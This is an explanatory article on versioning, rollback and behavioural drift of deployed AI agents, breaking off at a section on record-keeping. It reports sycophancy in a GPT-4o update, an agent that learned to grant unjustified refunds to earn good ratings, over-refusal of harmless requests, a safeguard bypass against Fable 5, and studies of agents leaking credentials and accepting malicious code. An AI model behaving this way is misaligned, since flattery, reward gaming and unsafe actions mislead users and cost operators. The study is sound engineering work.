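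van Dongen and Guardiani (2026), in *Updating AI Agents safely in production*, give a hypothetical example. An agent that checks bank payments for fraud calls a tool that scores them from 0 to 10, and a suspicious payment gets an 8. Before the model sees the result, the operator installs a new version whose tool scores payments from 0 to 100. The agent resumes from its saved history, and the harness gives the model the old score together with the new tool's description. The model takes the 8 to mean 8 out of 100 and lets the payment through.

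Nothing crashes in this example, and checking set containment doesn't reveal the problem. L(old) ⊆ L(new) holds because every number from 0 to 10 is also valid in the range 0 to 100.

Other changes can cause similar mistakes. After an update changes the rules, the agent may still treat an approval that a person gave under the old rules as valid. If the operator removes a tool, the history still contains calls to it, and the model may ignore them or invent an explanation for them.

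Van Dongen and Guardiani, whose company Restate makes software for running long tasks, recommend that operators never alter a release after installing it and that every task finish on the release it started with. New tasks go to the newest release. Anthropic took a similar approach when it ran two versions of its research agent side by side.

The number of releases in use then depends on how long tasks last. If an operator ships two releases a day and some tasks wait 30 days for approval, about 61 releases may have to remain available. Keeping them costs almost nothing on services that charge only while a program runs, but it can be expensive on reserved servers. Old releases also need security fixes wherever they run.

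Pinning a task to its release doesn't isolate it completely. Old and new tasks may still share a cache or a customer database, so the fault in Ostrow's example can still occur. A hosted model or an outside tool can also change while the operator's own code stays the same. If the old release has a serious fault, the operator may have to move its tasks to a newer release or cancel and restart them.

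Pinning an agent to a release should not also freeze its permissions. According to ClawBeat, one lesson of OpenClaw's security audit was that long-running tasks need fresh permission checks, so that access ends as soon as someone revokes it. If an employee leaves the company on Monday, an agent that started work for them on Friday shouldn't keep their access just because its release hasn't changed.

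### Valid messages with a new meaning

An ordinary program often stops when it receives data in the wrong format, but a language model accepts almost any text, so the containment test passes whatever the other side writes. This helps when the change is harmless. If a tool renames the field "customer" to "client", the model will probably understand it. But when the meaning is unclear, the model may guess, and the operator gets a plausible mistake instead of an error message. The harness therefore needs to check tool results against a strict schema before the model sees them.

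Messages from the agent to its tools need the same care. Suppose a payment tool adds a required currency field, and an agent with the old description leaves it out. If the tool rejects the call, the operator learns about the version skew at once. If the tool defaults to dollars, a customer in Japan may pay 5,000 dollars instead of 5,000 yen.

Zhang and colleagues describe a real failure of this kind in Kafka. An old client sent a newer server a message in which the field for how long to keep a record had its default value. The server parsed the message correctly but interpreted the default to mean that it didn't need an expiry time. Other code then tried to use the missing time, and the system failed.

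Agents from different companies can't rely on a shared release schedule, so they need to agree on a protocol version, the set of rules for their messages. If one agent supports versions 3, 4 and 5 and the other supports 2, 3 and 4, they can use version 4. If they have no version in common, they should refuse to continue. A minimum version is also useful, because an attacker who can alter the first messages might otherwise make both agents use an old, insecure version.

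Agents that agree on a protocol share a message format, but they can still misunderstand each other. Suppose a purchasing agent sends a payment agent the message "approved". In the old release this meant that a manager had agreed to the purchase, but in the new one it means only that the price is within budget. If only the purchasing agent has been updated, the payment agent will pay for purchases that no manager has seen, even though both agents report the same protocol version.

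Developers can avoid some of these errors by giving a new meaning a new name, such as "within_budget", and by storing numbers with their units or scale. A fraud score saved as "8 out of 10" would have been unambiguous after the update. Developers can test for the remaining errors by starting tasks on the old release, stopping them halfway and finishing them on the new one, with enough repetitions to rule out chance.

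## What a rollback can and cannot undo

On 17 June 2026, most of the leading chat models in GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, were unavailable for about 69 minutes. GitHub's *Incident with Copilot Availability* (2026) traces the fault to an invalid configuration change, which engineers reverted. The change had only kept users from selecting the models, so reverting it left little else to repair.

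After a bad release, an operator can restore an agent's old software, as long as somebody has kept a copy. Stored data, such as the agent's memory and the customer database, stays as the bad release left it and may need repair. The operator can't undo actions the agent has already taken in the outside world, such as sending messages, and can only compensate for them.

### Six hours of a bad release

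Suppose an online shop's customer-service agent holds 500 conversations an hour and writes one note about the customer after each. The shop accepts returns for 30 days. At 09:00 the operator installs release 42, whose system prompt mistakenly gives the return period as 90 days. At 15:00 someone notices the mistake, and the operator rolls back to release 41.

By then the agent has held 3,000 conversations, and returns came up in 120 of them. Each time, it emailed the customer a promise of 90 days to return the order, noted the promise in its memory and changed the return deadline on the order. It also paid 30 refunds that the shop didn't owe and scheduled 20 reminder emails for the next morning.

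| What release 42 left | After the return to release 41 | What the operator still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| The wrong rule in the system prompt | New customers get the right answer | Nothing |
| 120 wrong notes | The agent reads them and may repeat the promise | Remove or correct them |
| 120 wrong deadlines in the order records | Staff and other programs keep using them | Correct them, unless someone has changed them since |
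| 20 scheduled reminders | They still go out | Cancel them before morning |
| 120 emails | Customers have them | Send a correction or keep the promise |
| 30 refunds | Customers have the money | Ask for it back or accept the loss |

The wrong notes can make release 41 look faulty too. If 12 of the 120 customers write again each day, the agent finds a note saying that the customer has 90 days, may confirm it, and writes a new note. After three days, up to 36 more notes could contain the error, even though release 41 has no fault. The operator should hide the suspect notes before release 41 starts work.

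Tools can also change in the meantime. tianpan.co's blog post *The Rollback That Couldn't* describes a hypothetical operator who returns to last week's prompt. The prompt mentions a tool called "lookup_order", which another team has since renamed "orders.search". The memory is full of summaries in the newer prompt's format, which the agent now mistakes for user instructions. The operator is running an old prompt with new tools and new memory, a combination nobody has tested. The post recommends versioning all three together. Even then, an operator can't restore a tool that belongs to another company, so it has to test the old release against the current tools.

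### Repairing the memory

A snapshot is a copy of everything in a data store at one moment. Restoring the 09:00 snapshot of the agent's memory would remove the 120 wrong notes, along with 2,880 correct ones. Restoring the shop's order database would do more damage, because staff and other programs recorded new orders and addresses during the same six hours. Snapshots work best for a data store that only the agent writes to, or one with so many errors that little is worth saving. They also have to predate the fault. If the operator keeps snapshots for 14 days and discovers a fault after 20, all of them may contain it.

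The operator can be more selective if every write is tagged with the release that made it. It can then hide the 3,000 notes from release 42, check them and restore the 2,880 good ones. Timestamps aren't a reliable substitute, because two releases write at the same time during a staged release. Tags are the better choice when good and bad writes are mixed, but the operator has to start using them before anything goes wrong.

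Amazon keeps a similar record for an agent that diagnoses equipment alarms in its warehouses. The log includes the version, inputs and outputs of every tool call (Kujanpää, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems*). If a version of a tool turns out to be wrong, engineers can look up the alarms for which the agent used it.

Tags alone would miss the 36 notes that release 41 wrote based on earlier notes. To find those, the operator also needs a record of which notes the agent read before writing each new one. The operator can then follow that record forward from the 120 wrong notes.

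LinkedIn avoids much of this work by limiting what its customer-support agent can remember. *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that keeps only short-term context for the task at hand. Anything it should know for longer goes into versioned files, such as prompts and collections of help articles, which have to pass an evaluation before the agent uses them. If a new file causes trouble, the operator points the agent back to the previous one. Refreshing the help articles leaves the old set in place and changes only a pointer to the current set.

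This helped when errors got into the search index the agent uses to find articles. Rebuilding the index would have taken hours, but LinkedIn recovered in minutes by redirecting searches to a collection it knew to be safe. Versioned files suit knowledge that many customers share and that can wait to be checked. They are less suitable for an assistant that should remember what one person told it this morning, whose operator will still need tags.

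### Compensating for what the agent has done

A compensating action is a new action that offsets an earlier one. If an agent wrongly cancelled an order, the shop can place it again, but the parcel will arrive late, or not at all if the item has sold out.

Compensation needs its own safeguards. Before correcting a deadline in the example, the repair program should check that the record still has the value that release 42 wrote. If an employee has changed it since, a person should decide what to do. The program also needs to record each correction immediately, or a crash and restart halfway through could charge a customer twice.

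Keeping the agent's promise is sometimes cheaper than withdrawing it. If a quarter of the 120 customers use the longer period and each late return costs the shop €20, honouring every promise costs €600. Writing to all 120 customers to withdraw the offer might cost more in staff time and complaints.

Some actions have no good compensation. Kujanpää and colleagues point out that an expensive action taken against the wrong cause is hard to reverse in a warehouse, where faults spread between machines within minutes. Before their agent shuts down a robot with a faulty suction cup, it must establish either that the other robots can handle the flow of items or that the faulty robot makes so many errors that keeping it running would be worse.

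Delaying messages gives an operator a chance to cancel them, but only if the operator notices the fault quickly. The shop's agent sent 20 wrong promises an hour, so with a ten-minute delay, about three would still have been unsent at 15:00 and about 117 would have gone out.

### Rolling back a robot

An operator can roll back a web service by sending requests to servers that still run the old version. Only one version can control a robot arm at a time, and the arm may be holding something when the operator wants to switch. The old version then has to continue from a position it might never have reached on its own, under rules that may have changed since it last ran.

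*Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) treats a rollback for a physical robot as both restoring the earlier version and checking it again against the rules now in force. The researchers built a simulated robot arm with separate software modules for grasping, aligning and placing objects. They activated upgraded modules, disturbed the robot and counted how often a rollback returned it to a safe, working state. They did this 48 times in each of five runs.

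| Disturbance | Successful rollbacks |
|---|---|
| Noisy sensors | 78.3% |
| Objects in unfamiliar arrangements | 80.0% |
| Delayed movements | 81.7% |
| All three together | 78.3% |
| Overall | 79.6% |

About 49 of the 240 rollbacks failed. One likely reason is that the old software had to work under the same disturbance as the new. For example, a noisy sensor stays noisy after a rollback. Results varied much less between disturbances than between runs, so it is unclear which disturbance is hardest to recover from. The team didn't compare a variant that left out only the repeat check, so the effect of that check alone is unknown.

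An upgrade can also make it harder to roll back. Qin and colleagues describe a new grasping module that grips 40% harder and skips a check of the gripper's alignment. The rollback procedure relied on that check. A monitor that looks at one action at a time finds nothing wrong, because every grasp stays below the force limit and the check was optional.

Before activating an upgrade, the team's system tests whether the robot could still recover if the new version failed. The team estimates that without this test, only 58.3% of rollbacks would succeed. They calculated that figure from the full system's logs instead of rerunning the experiment, though reruns of two other variants came within two percentage points of the calculated figures.

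These precautions may have made the robot slightly less capable. It completed 67.4% of its tasks in the final round, compared with 72.9% when every upgrade went live immediately, though the difference could be due to chance. But the rate of unsafe activations was zero with the precautions and 60% without them.

### Going back, repairing forward or restricting the agent

Rolling back is usually the best choice if the old release worked well, is still available and can read the data the new one has written. Rolling forward is better if the old release can't read that data, as in the shared-cache example, or has a security hole that attackers are using.

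How long each option takes also matters. Suppose the shop can restore release 41 in ten minutes or write and test a corrected release 43 in two hours. Rolling back would allow about three more wrong promises, compared with 40 if the shop waits for release 43.

If neither is ready, the operator can restrict the agent. The shop could withdraw the agent's permission to pay refunds and pass every question about returns to staff, who would get about 20 extra conversations an hour while the agent handled the other 480. Waymo similarly restricted freeway driving before its software repair was ready. A restriction works well if the operator can separate the faulty task from the rest. If the fault affects the agent's judgement in general, the operator may have to stop the agent altogether.

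Amazon's warehouse agent combines these methods. If a tool raises an error, the agent keeps using its other tools but goes back to writing its own code for that step, which is slower. Engineers then generate a corrected tool, test it on cases that weren't used to generate it, and review it by hand before releasing it. Because the agent doesn't depend on any particular version of a tool, they can install or withdraw the correction by changing a setting.

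### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI made a quick repair before fully rolling back an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. It described the episode in two 2025 accounts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, or overly agreeable. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

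By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the problem. On Monday it began rolling back to the previous version of the model. The rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new faults.

The prompt could only counteract the sycophancy, which came from training. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The reliable way to remove the tendency quickly was to replace the weights.

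Around 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time. The rollback changed the answers they got afterward, but it didn't undo the results of acting on earlier advice. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT's memory of a user could make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Replacing the model doesn't by itself correct that memory.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

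A provider may also have to withdraw a model it considers sound. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, for a small group of cybersecurity partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. On 12 June, a US export-control directive ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

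The directive didn't cover US citizens, but they lost access too. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

What happened to an agent that depended on Fable 5 varied with the software around it:

- Programs that requested Fable 5 by name through Anthropic's API got errors, according to the newsletter Claude Marketplaces. New sessions fell back to the user's default model or to Claude Opus 4.8.
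- Amazon Web Services revoked access to both models in all regions and told customers that they could keep using the others, as a notice on IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) shows.
- GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 throughout Copilot, where users could still choose Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 or Haiku 4.5.
- Cosmic, a company that runs agents for managing website content, moved every agent on Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 automatically. Spiro (2026), in *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back*, says that its customers had no downtime.

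An automatic fallback keeps an agent working, but on a model that its owner may never have tested with the agent's prompts and tools. This is probably better than stopping if the agent drafts web pages, but if it approves payments, an error may be safer because someone then has to check the replacement model before the agent resumes.

Some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after government approval on 26 June. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the government lifted the controls on 30 June, as Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July, almost 19 days after the directive.

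Users got back a slightly different release. The directive had followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which now blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8 and notifies the user, so an agent set to use Fable 5 can receive answers from two models during one task.

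The temporary fallback also caused lasting version skew. Cosmic made Fable 5 available again at once, but the agents it had moved to Opus 4.8 stayed there unless their owners switched them back. Two agents that had both run on Fable 5 in early June could therefore be using different models in July if only one owner had switched back. An operator that switches models automatically should record each agent's original model so it can later offer to switch the agent back.

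### Keeping the old model available

To roll back to an earlier model, an operator needs that model's weights and a system that can run them. The system includes the software that loads the weights, the exact input format the model requires, any classifiers that screen requests, and enough suitable chips. A model with a trillion parameters at one byte each takes up 1 TB, which is cheap to keep on disk. Running it requires at least 13 chips with 80 GB of memory each just to hold the weights, and a busy service needs many such groups. An operator that has given all its chips to the new model must free some of them before it can run the old one.

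Keeping some chips ready for the old model makes a rollback faster but costs money every hour. It makes most sense in the first days after a release, when a rollback is most likely. After that, the operator can keep only the old model's files and accept a slower rollback. The operator should still start the old model occasionally and test it, because new drivers or a changed database can make it unusable even if the files are intact.

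Customers of a hosted model can't keep the weights, so they can go back only to versions that the provider still serves. According to Claude Marketplaces, Anthropic had scheduled Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 to retire on 15 June, three days into the suspension, so anyone who had chosen either model as a fallback for Fable 5 would have needed a different one. GitHub (2026) later announced that it would remove six models from Copilot on 1 September, including Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. A customer that relies on a fallback model needs to know when that model will retire and test a successor before then.

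Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. A company that keeps a copy can return to it whenever it likes, and no provider can take it away, but nobody can recall it either. The developer can delete the files from its website and publish a corrected version, but this doesn't change the copies on other people's machines. Some users will have altered the weights or passed them on under another name, and the developer has no list of who has them.

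Anthropic could disable Fable 5 within hours because the weights were on its own servers and those of a few cloud companies. When Anthropic investigated the Amazon report, it found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities. One was Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which has published the weights of earlier Kimi models. An order to withdraw an open-weight model could stop companies from hosting it, but people who had already downloaded the weights could keep using them.

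## How copies of an AI agent come to behave differently

Rolling back to an earlier release makes two copies behave alike only if the release caused the difference. Copies with the same version number can also run on different chips, use different tools or have months of different notes in memory. The table lists the main causes of such differences, starting with what a provider installs and ending with changes inside a single copy.

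| Cause | Does a version label show it? | Can anyone reverse it? | How fast does it build? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different releases | Yes, if the label covers every part | Yes, while the old release is available | At once |
| A model name that the provider points to a new model | No, if the log contains only the name | The customer can request a fixed version, while the provider serves it | At once |
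| Experiments and hidden settings | Often not | The provider can, but the customer usually can't | At once |
| Different chips and compilers | No | The provider can, after finding the fault | At once, though the share of affected requests can grow |
| Different tools and permissions | Only if the label covers them | Yes, except for tools that belong to others | At once, or gradually if the agent makes its own tools |
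| Accumulated memory | No | Yes, by removing entries, if somebody can find the right ones | Over hundreds of tasks, or after a single incident |
| Training for one customer or site | Only if each set of weights has its own label | Yes, by restoring saved weights, which also removes useful learning | Gradually, with each round of training |

### Telling divergence from chance

Identical copies can give different answers by chance, because a language model usually picks each word at random from several likely ones. Suppose an agent grants a certain borderline refund request 30% of the time. If two identical copies each receive the request once, the chance that they disagree is 2 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 42%. A single disagreement is therefore very weak evidence that the copies differ.

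Behavioural divergence is a difference in the probabilities. One way to measure it, for copies A and B in a given situation, is

½ Σ |P_A(a) − P_B(a)|

where the sum covers every action a that either copy might take. The result is 0 if both copies have the same probabilities and 1 if they never choose the same action. If copy A refunds 30% of the time, asks for a receipt 60% and refuses 10%, and copy B does so 50%, 40% and 10% of the time, the distance is ½ × (0.2 + 0.2 + 0), or 0.2.

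Testers can only estimate these probabilities by running each copy many times. If two identical copies each grant the refund 30% of the time, their measured rates over ten runs each will differ by about 16 percentage points on average. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 30% and 50%, with a 5% false-alarm rate, testers need about 93 runs of each copy. They can also compare two batches of runs from copy A to see how much its results vary by chance. Every run should start from the same saved memory, or the tests will change the copy they are measuring.

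Chance can also produce a lasting difference if an agent stores the result. Kujanpää and colleagues ran the pipeline that writes tools for Amazon's warehouse agent 30 times. Each run produced a library for the same 44 steps, in which 39 to 43 tools passed all their tests. The tool for one step passed in 19 of the 30 runs. If two warehouses each ran the pipeline once, there would be a 46% chance that only one of them got a fully correct version of that tool. The faulty versions failed on at most three unusual cases out of about 200, but they would fail on the same cases every time until somebody replaced them. Amazon can avoid this difference by using one library for several sites.

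### One name for several versions

Different releases are the easiest cause to trace, provided that the record includes the version of the whole product, not just the model. Anthropic's faulty changes to Claude Code in spring 2026 did not affect its API, so the model's name alone would not have distinguished the faulty copies from the others.

A model alias is a name that the provider can point to a newer model. Suppose "assistant-latest" refers to a June model until 10:00 on Monday and to a September model after that. Every agent that requests the alias switches models at 10:00, while agents pinned to the June model do not change. The customer's logs show "assistant-latest" both before and after the switch, so unless the provider also reports the exact version behind each answer, the customer can only infer the change from the agents' behaviour.

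Operators sometimes create differences on purpose, to run experiments. Wang and colleagues describe how LinkedIn compared two versions of its customer-support agent by randomly assigning half of the users in the test to each. Users kept the same version for the full two weeks so that nobody's results mixed the two. A user who asked the same question five times would therefore have reached the same version each time, with no sign that other users had a different one. The new version raised the share of users who solved their problem without human staff by 9.0 percentage points for questions and 4.8 points for cancellations, and it raised the share of requests sent to the right place by 30.6 points.

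The company that runs such experiments can easily reverse them. They are a problem for an outside auditor because the auditor's test account may be in one group while most of the complaints come from the other.

### Anthropic's three bugs in 2025

After the Claude 3 models launched in 2024, some users complained that the models had got worse. Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied that tens of thousands of identical servers all loaded the same model file, which never changed, and that the company saw no way for the models' behavior to drift. Willison, a software developer, reproduced the reply on a blog.

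By August 2025, Anthropic was running its models on three kinds of chips: Amazon's Trainium, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. It aimed for the same quality on all of them. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) describes three bugs that made Claude's answers to some requests worse in August and September, while other requests to the same named model worked normally.

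| Fault | Models affected | Dates | Where it occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | 5 August to 4 September, with the full repair taking until 18 September | Almost entirely Anthropic's own service |
| Answers contained stray characters | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 | 25 to 28 August | TPUs in Anthropic's own service |
| The same fault | Sonnet 4 | 25 August to 2 September | TPUs in Anthropic's own service |
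| The most likely word disappeared from the choices | Haiku 3.5, Opus 3 and probably some of Sonnet 4 | Late August to 4 September for Haiku 3.5, and to 12 September for Opus 3 | TPUs in Anthropic's own service |

The routing fault sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for a coming version with a context window of a million tokens. (The context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once, measured in tokens, which are words and pieces of words.) At first this affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers increased the share. It reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues*.

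The routing was also "sticky", meaning that a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to have later messages sent there too. Lockwood explains that Anthropic keeps a session on one server so that it can reuse stored computations from earlier in the conversation, but this concentrates a fault on fewer users. Suppose 16% of messages go to the wrong server and each session has 20 messages. If the system routed each message separately, 97% of sessions would have at least one bad message, and the average session would have about three. If it always kept a session on its first server, 16% of sessions would have 20 bad messages and the rest would have none. The average quality is the same, but in the second case one user finds the agent hopeless while a colleague finds nothing wrong. Repeating the request in the same session would only test the same server again.

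About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. Misrouting was much rarer on other companies' clouds, where it peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and less than 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI.

A wrong setting on the TPU servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so an English answer could contain Thai or Chinese characters, and code could contain obvious syntax errors.

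Before Claude chooses a token, the software ranks the candidates and keeps only the most likely ones. The model calculated the probabilities in 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates the program into instructions for the chip, converted some steps to 32-bit numbers to run faster. Two steps could then produce different results for which token was most likely, and the software could drop that token from the candidates. Anthropic had added a workaround for one such problem in December 2024. In August 2025 its engineers rewrote the code and removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause.

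The workaround had been hiding another bug, in a fast, approximate method for finding the top candidates. The method sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only with certain model configurations and batch sizes. The batch size is the number of requests a chip processes together, so the quality of one user's answer could depend on how many other people were using the server. The fault also came and went when engineers switched debugging tools on or off. Anthropic replaced the approximate method with an exact one that was slightly less efficient. This change could slightly alter which words were candidates, and the company suggested that customers might want to readjust the setting that controls this.

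Anthropic's own tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy controls limited which conversations engineers could read, and the overlapping faults produced contradictory reports. Anthropic also took time to establish which models were affected. Its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), listed Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 on 9 September and added Opus 3 three days later. The company has since decided to run quality tests continuously on the servers customers use. The programmer Mike Hearn, quoted by InfoQ, thought Anthropic relied too much on such tests and seemed to lack simple automated checks of individual functions. His criticism seems fair for the compiler bug, because checking the fast method's top candidates against the exact method's would not have depended on whether Claude recovered from its mistakes.

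A log that recorded only "Sonnet 4" for each request would have shown none of these differences. Identifying the affected requests would also have required recording the server group, the chip type and the version of the compiled software.

### Tools that an agent makes for itself

An operator can usually see and reverse a change to one copy's tools or permissions in the settings. Tools that an agent writes or finds during its work are harder to track. Copies that start with identical tools can have different ones a month later because their users asked for different things.

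In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents act safely when they can reuse tools they wrote earlier. They used eight models and 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless, such as extracting the files from an archive, and the agent could save a tool it wrote for the job. The second was similar but contained a trap, such as an archive built to overwrite a system file. On average, the agents behaved unsafely in 65.5% of the second tasks. Sometimes the saved tool was faulty, and sometimes the agent left out a check when using a sound one. The researchers designed each pair around a known type of security flaw, so the figure doesn't estimate how often agents behave unsafely in ordinary work.

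Agents were even worse at rejecting external tools. The researchers hid malicious code in popular software projects, and the best of six models refused only 7.28% of them. When explicitly told to assess each project's safety, that model refused 69.0%. One copy of an agent could therefore pick up malicious code that another copy lacks, simply because their searches found different projects.

### Same release, different histories

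Many agents keep notes from one task to the next. Anthropic, for example, describes a process called "dreaming" that helps Claude organise its memory and correct mistakes. Two copies with different notes receive different inputs even when users ask them the same question.

To measure the effect, researchers have to separate the influence of the agent's memory from that of changes in its work. Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, first had an agent handle 1,867 emails from a mailbox at the American energy company Enron in the period before its collapse. The agent's rule violations mounted, but so did those of an agent without memory, because the emails were becoming more numerous and more sensitive.

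The team then built up an agent's memory from a series of office tasks and saved a frozen copy of that memory after every 200 interactions. It ran the same 40 test requests with each copy, without letting the tests add to the memory. The copies were in effect one agent release with histories of different lengths. The team also ran each request without memory. It counted a violation only if the agent with memory did something unsafe, the agent without memory didn't, and the unsafe content could have come only from an identifiable stored item.

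Violations generally became more common as the memory grew. In simulations of a medical practice and a university office, memory systems that searched widely through old records reached violation rates of about 30–50%, while a system that used only recent exchanges often stayed at 10–20%. Everyday rates would be lower, because the team had picked some of the test requests for causing trouble in a trial run, but randomly chosen requests showed the same upward trend. The trend usually remained after the history was shuffled, which suggests that what a copy has stored matters more than the order it arrived in.

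In one failure, an agent's memory system took two emails about severance pay, one promising an employee £15,000 and the other promising a colleague £25,000, and summarised them as a range for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the agent promised £20,000. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) identifies repeated summarising as the main way stored knowledge drifts from the truth. It also describes agents that learn a clumsy workaround and keep using it.

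Al-Tawaha and colleagues found a similar trend in OpenClaw and another self-hosted agent, SecLaw. They filled the agents' memory with up to 20,000 tokens of routine programming work and gave them 20 tasks that involved files with secret credentials. Longer memory led to more leaks in all seven combinations of model and agent. With GPT-5.4, the leak rate levelled off at 10% (two tasks) in OpenClaw but reached 30% (six tasks) in SecLaw. No agent warned that its actions were unsafe.

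Harmless experience can also make an agent more willing to follow harmful instructions. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept the model weights fixed, let agents collect notes from ordinary web tasks, and then measured how often the agents carried out harmful tasks. The researchers also replaced the notes with extra instructions of the same length to check whether longer prompts alone caused the effect.

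| Model | Harmful tasks carried out before | With notes from harmless tasks | With extra instructions of the same length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The extra length made little difference, so the content of the notes must account for most of the increase. The notes mainly describe how to complete tasks and rarely cover when to refuse them. In a separate set of household tasks, the agents became less safe early on, and none returned to its starting level of safety. When agents also stored notes about refusing harmful requests, they became safer but began to refuse harmless ones. A copy at a company with only routine work might therefore become too willing to act, while a copy of the same release at a company that receives many abusive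 requests might refuse too much.

Memory can also change an agent abruptly. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer-service agent for 100 rounds and gave it ten test questions after every tenth round. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when unsafe answers suddenly became common. According to the logs, the agent had recently granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and had then started to treat refunds as a way to earn good ratings. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes the same mechanism, in which an agent stores interactions that earned good feedback and retrieves them when a similar case comes up. A second copy that never dealt with that customer might have kept behaving well, but one simulated history with ten questions at each check is too little evidence to estimate how often this happens.

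Shao and colleagues also tested a coding agent that used Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent worked through a set of programming problems three times and saved the strategies it learned. Its refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decision raised the rate to 66.9%. Deleting the saved strategies should restore the original behaviour, because the weights never changed, but the agent would also lose the improvement in programming that came from them.

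A more selective repair requires finding the memory entries responsible. *DriftGuard* (2026) compares paired runs of the agent to isolate the effect of a memory. It checks whether the memory changes which tool the agent picks, what values it gives the tool, or how it arranges the steps. It separately checks whether the change affected security or the success of the task, since a different plan can be just as good.

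### Training a copy on its own work

Some agents learn by changing their weights. These changes are harder to inspect than changes to memory, because no single entry contains the new behavior. If an operator trains a separate copy for each customer, a label such as "release 12" no longer identifies the weights, so each copy needs its own new label after every round of training.

Shao and colleagues tested two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models for harmful answers every ten steps during 200 steps of training, in which each model set itself coding tasks and learned by solving them. The models gradually became less safe, even though the training data contained nothing openly harmful. The refund agent, by contrast, changed suddenly. For one model trained with this method, extra safety training afterwards raised the share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level. Restoring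 the weights saved before this training would undo the decline completely, but it would also undo any gain in coding skill.

LinkedIn updates its support agent by revising its prompts instead of retraining the model, because its support information changes too often for retraining, according to Wang and colleagues. An automated process, usually run once a week, generates variants of the prompts, scores them, combines the best and repeats. In one small test with 30 cases, the average accuracy of the prompts rose from 62.6% to 68.0% in two generations. The process discards any prompt that breaks one of the company's business rules, however well it scores.

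LinkedIn also avoids keeping separate code for each line of business, because it wants to keep behaviour from diverging and spread improvements to all of them. Ten business lines that each ran their own weekly process could produce up to 520 versions a year, while a shared process would produce at most 52.

### When a difference is useful

A warehouse with older robots may need its agent to tolerate more errors before shutting a robot down. Amazon gives every site the same tools but stores each site's thresholds separately. The agents behave differently, but someone chose the difference, can read it as a number and can change it without altering the rest of the agent. An agent that has learned to give refunds in return for good ratings has also adapted to its surroundings, but nobody chose that change and the shop loses money from it.

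An agent should also apply what it learns only where it is relevant. A customer who likes cheap flights may want an agent to remember this for the next trip, but not to choose the cheapest option for backing up the company's data. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in 105 work scenarios where a stored preference, such as thrift or impatience, should have had no effect. The preferences led agents to give their tools worse input values in 38–83% of cases, compared with 5–12% when the memory contained only neutral facts. The researchers had repeatedly refined the scenarios to expose this weakness, so the rates are probably higher than in normal use. Neither instructions to ignore irrelevant memories nor filters meant to remove them fully solved the problem.

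To tell whether a copy has adapted well, an operator therefore has to test it on other work too. If a travel-booking agent books better trips for its owner and still handles backups as it did at first, the difference is probably useful. If it handles backups differently too, the preference has spread to a task where nobody wanted it.

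## Knowing which version each copy is running

Suppose a customer of the online shop complains that its agent promised 90 days to return an order. The conversation took place at 14:05 on Tuesday 15 September, while the faulty release 42 was in use. To find out whether the release, the agent's memory or chance caused the promise, an investigator first has to know exactly what that copy was running at that minute. The release number isn't enough, because copies of the same release can differ.

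### A record for 14:05

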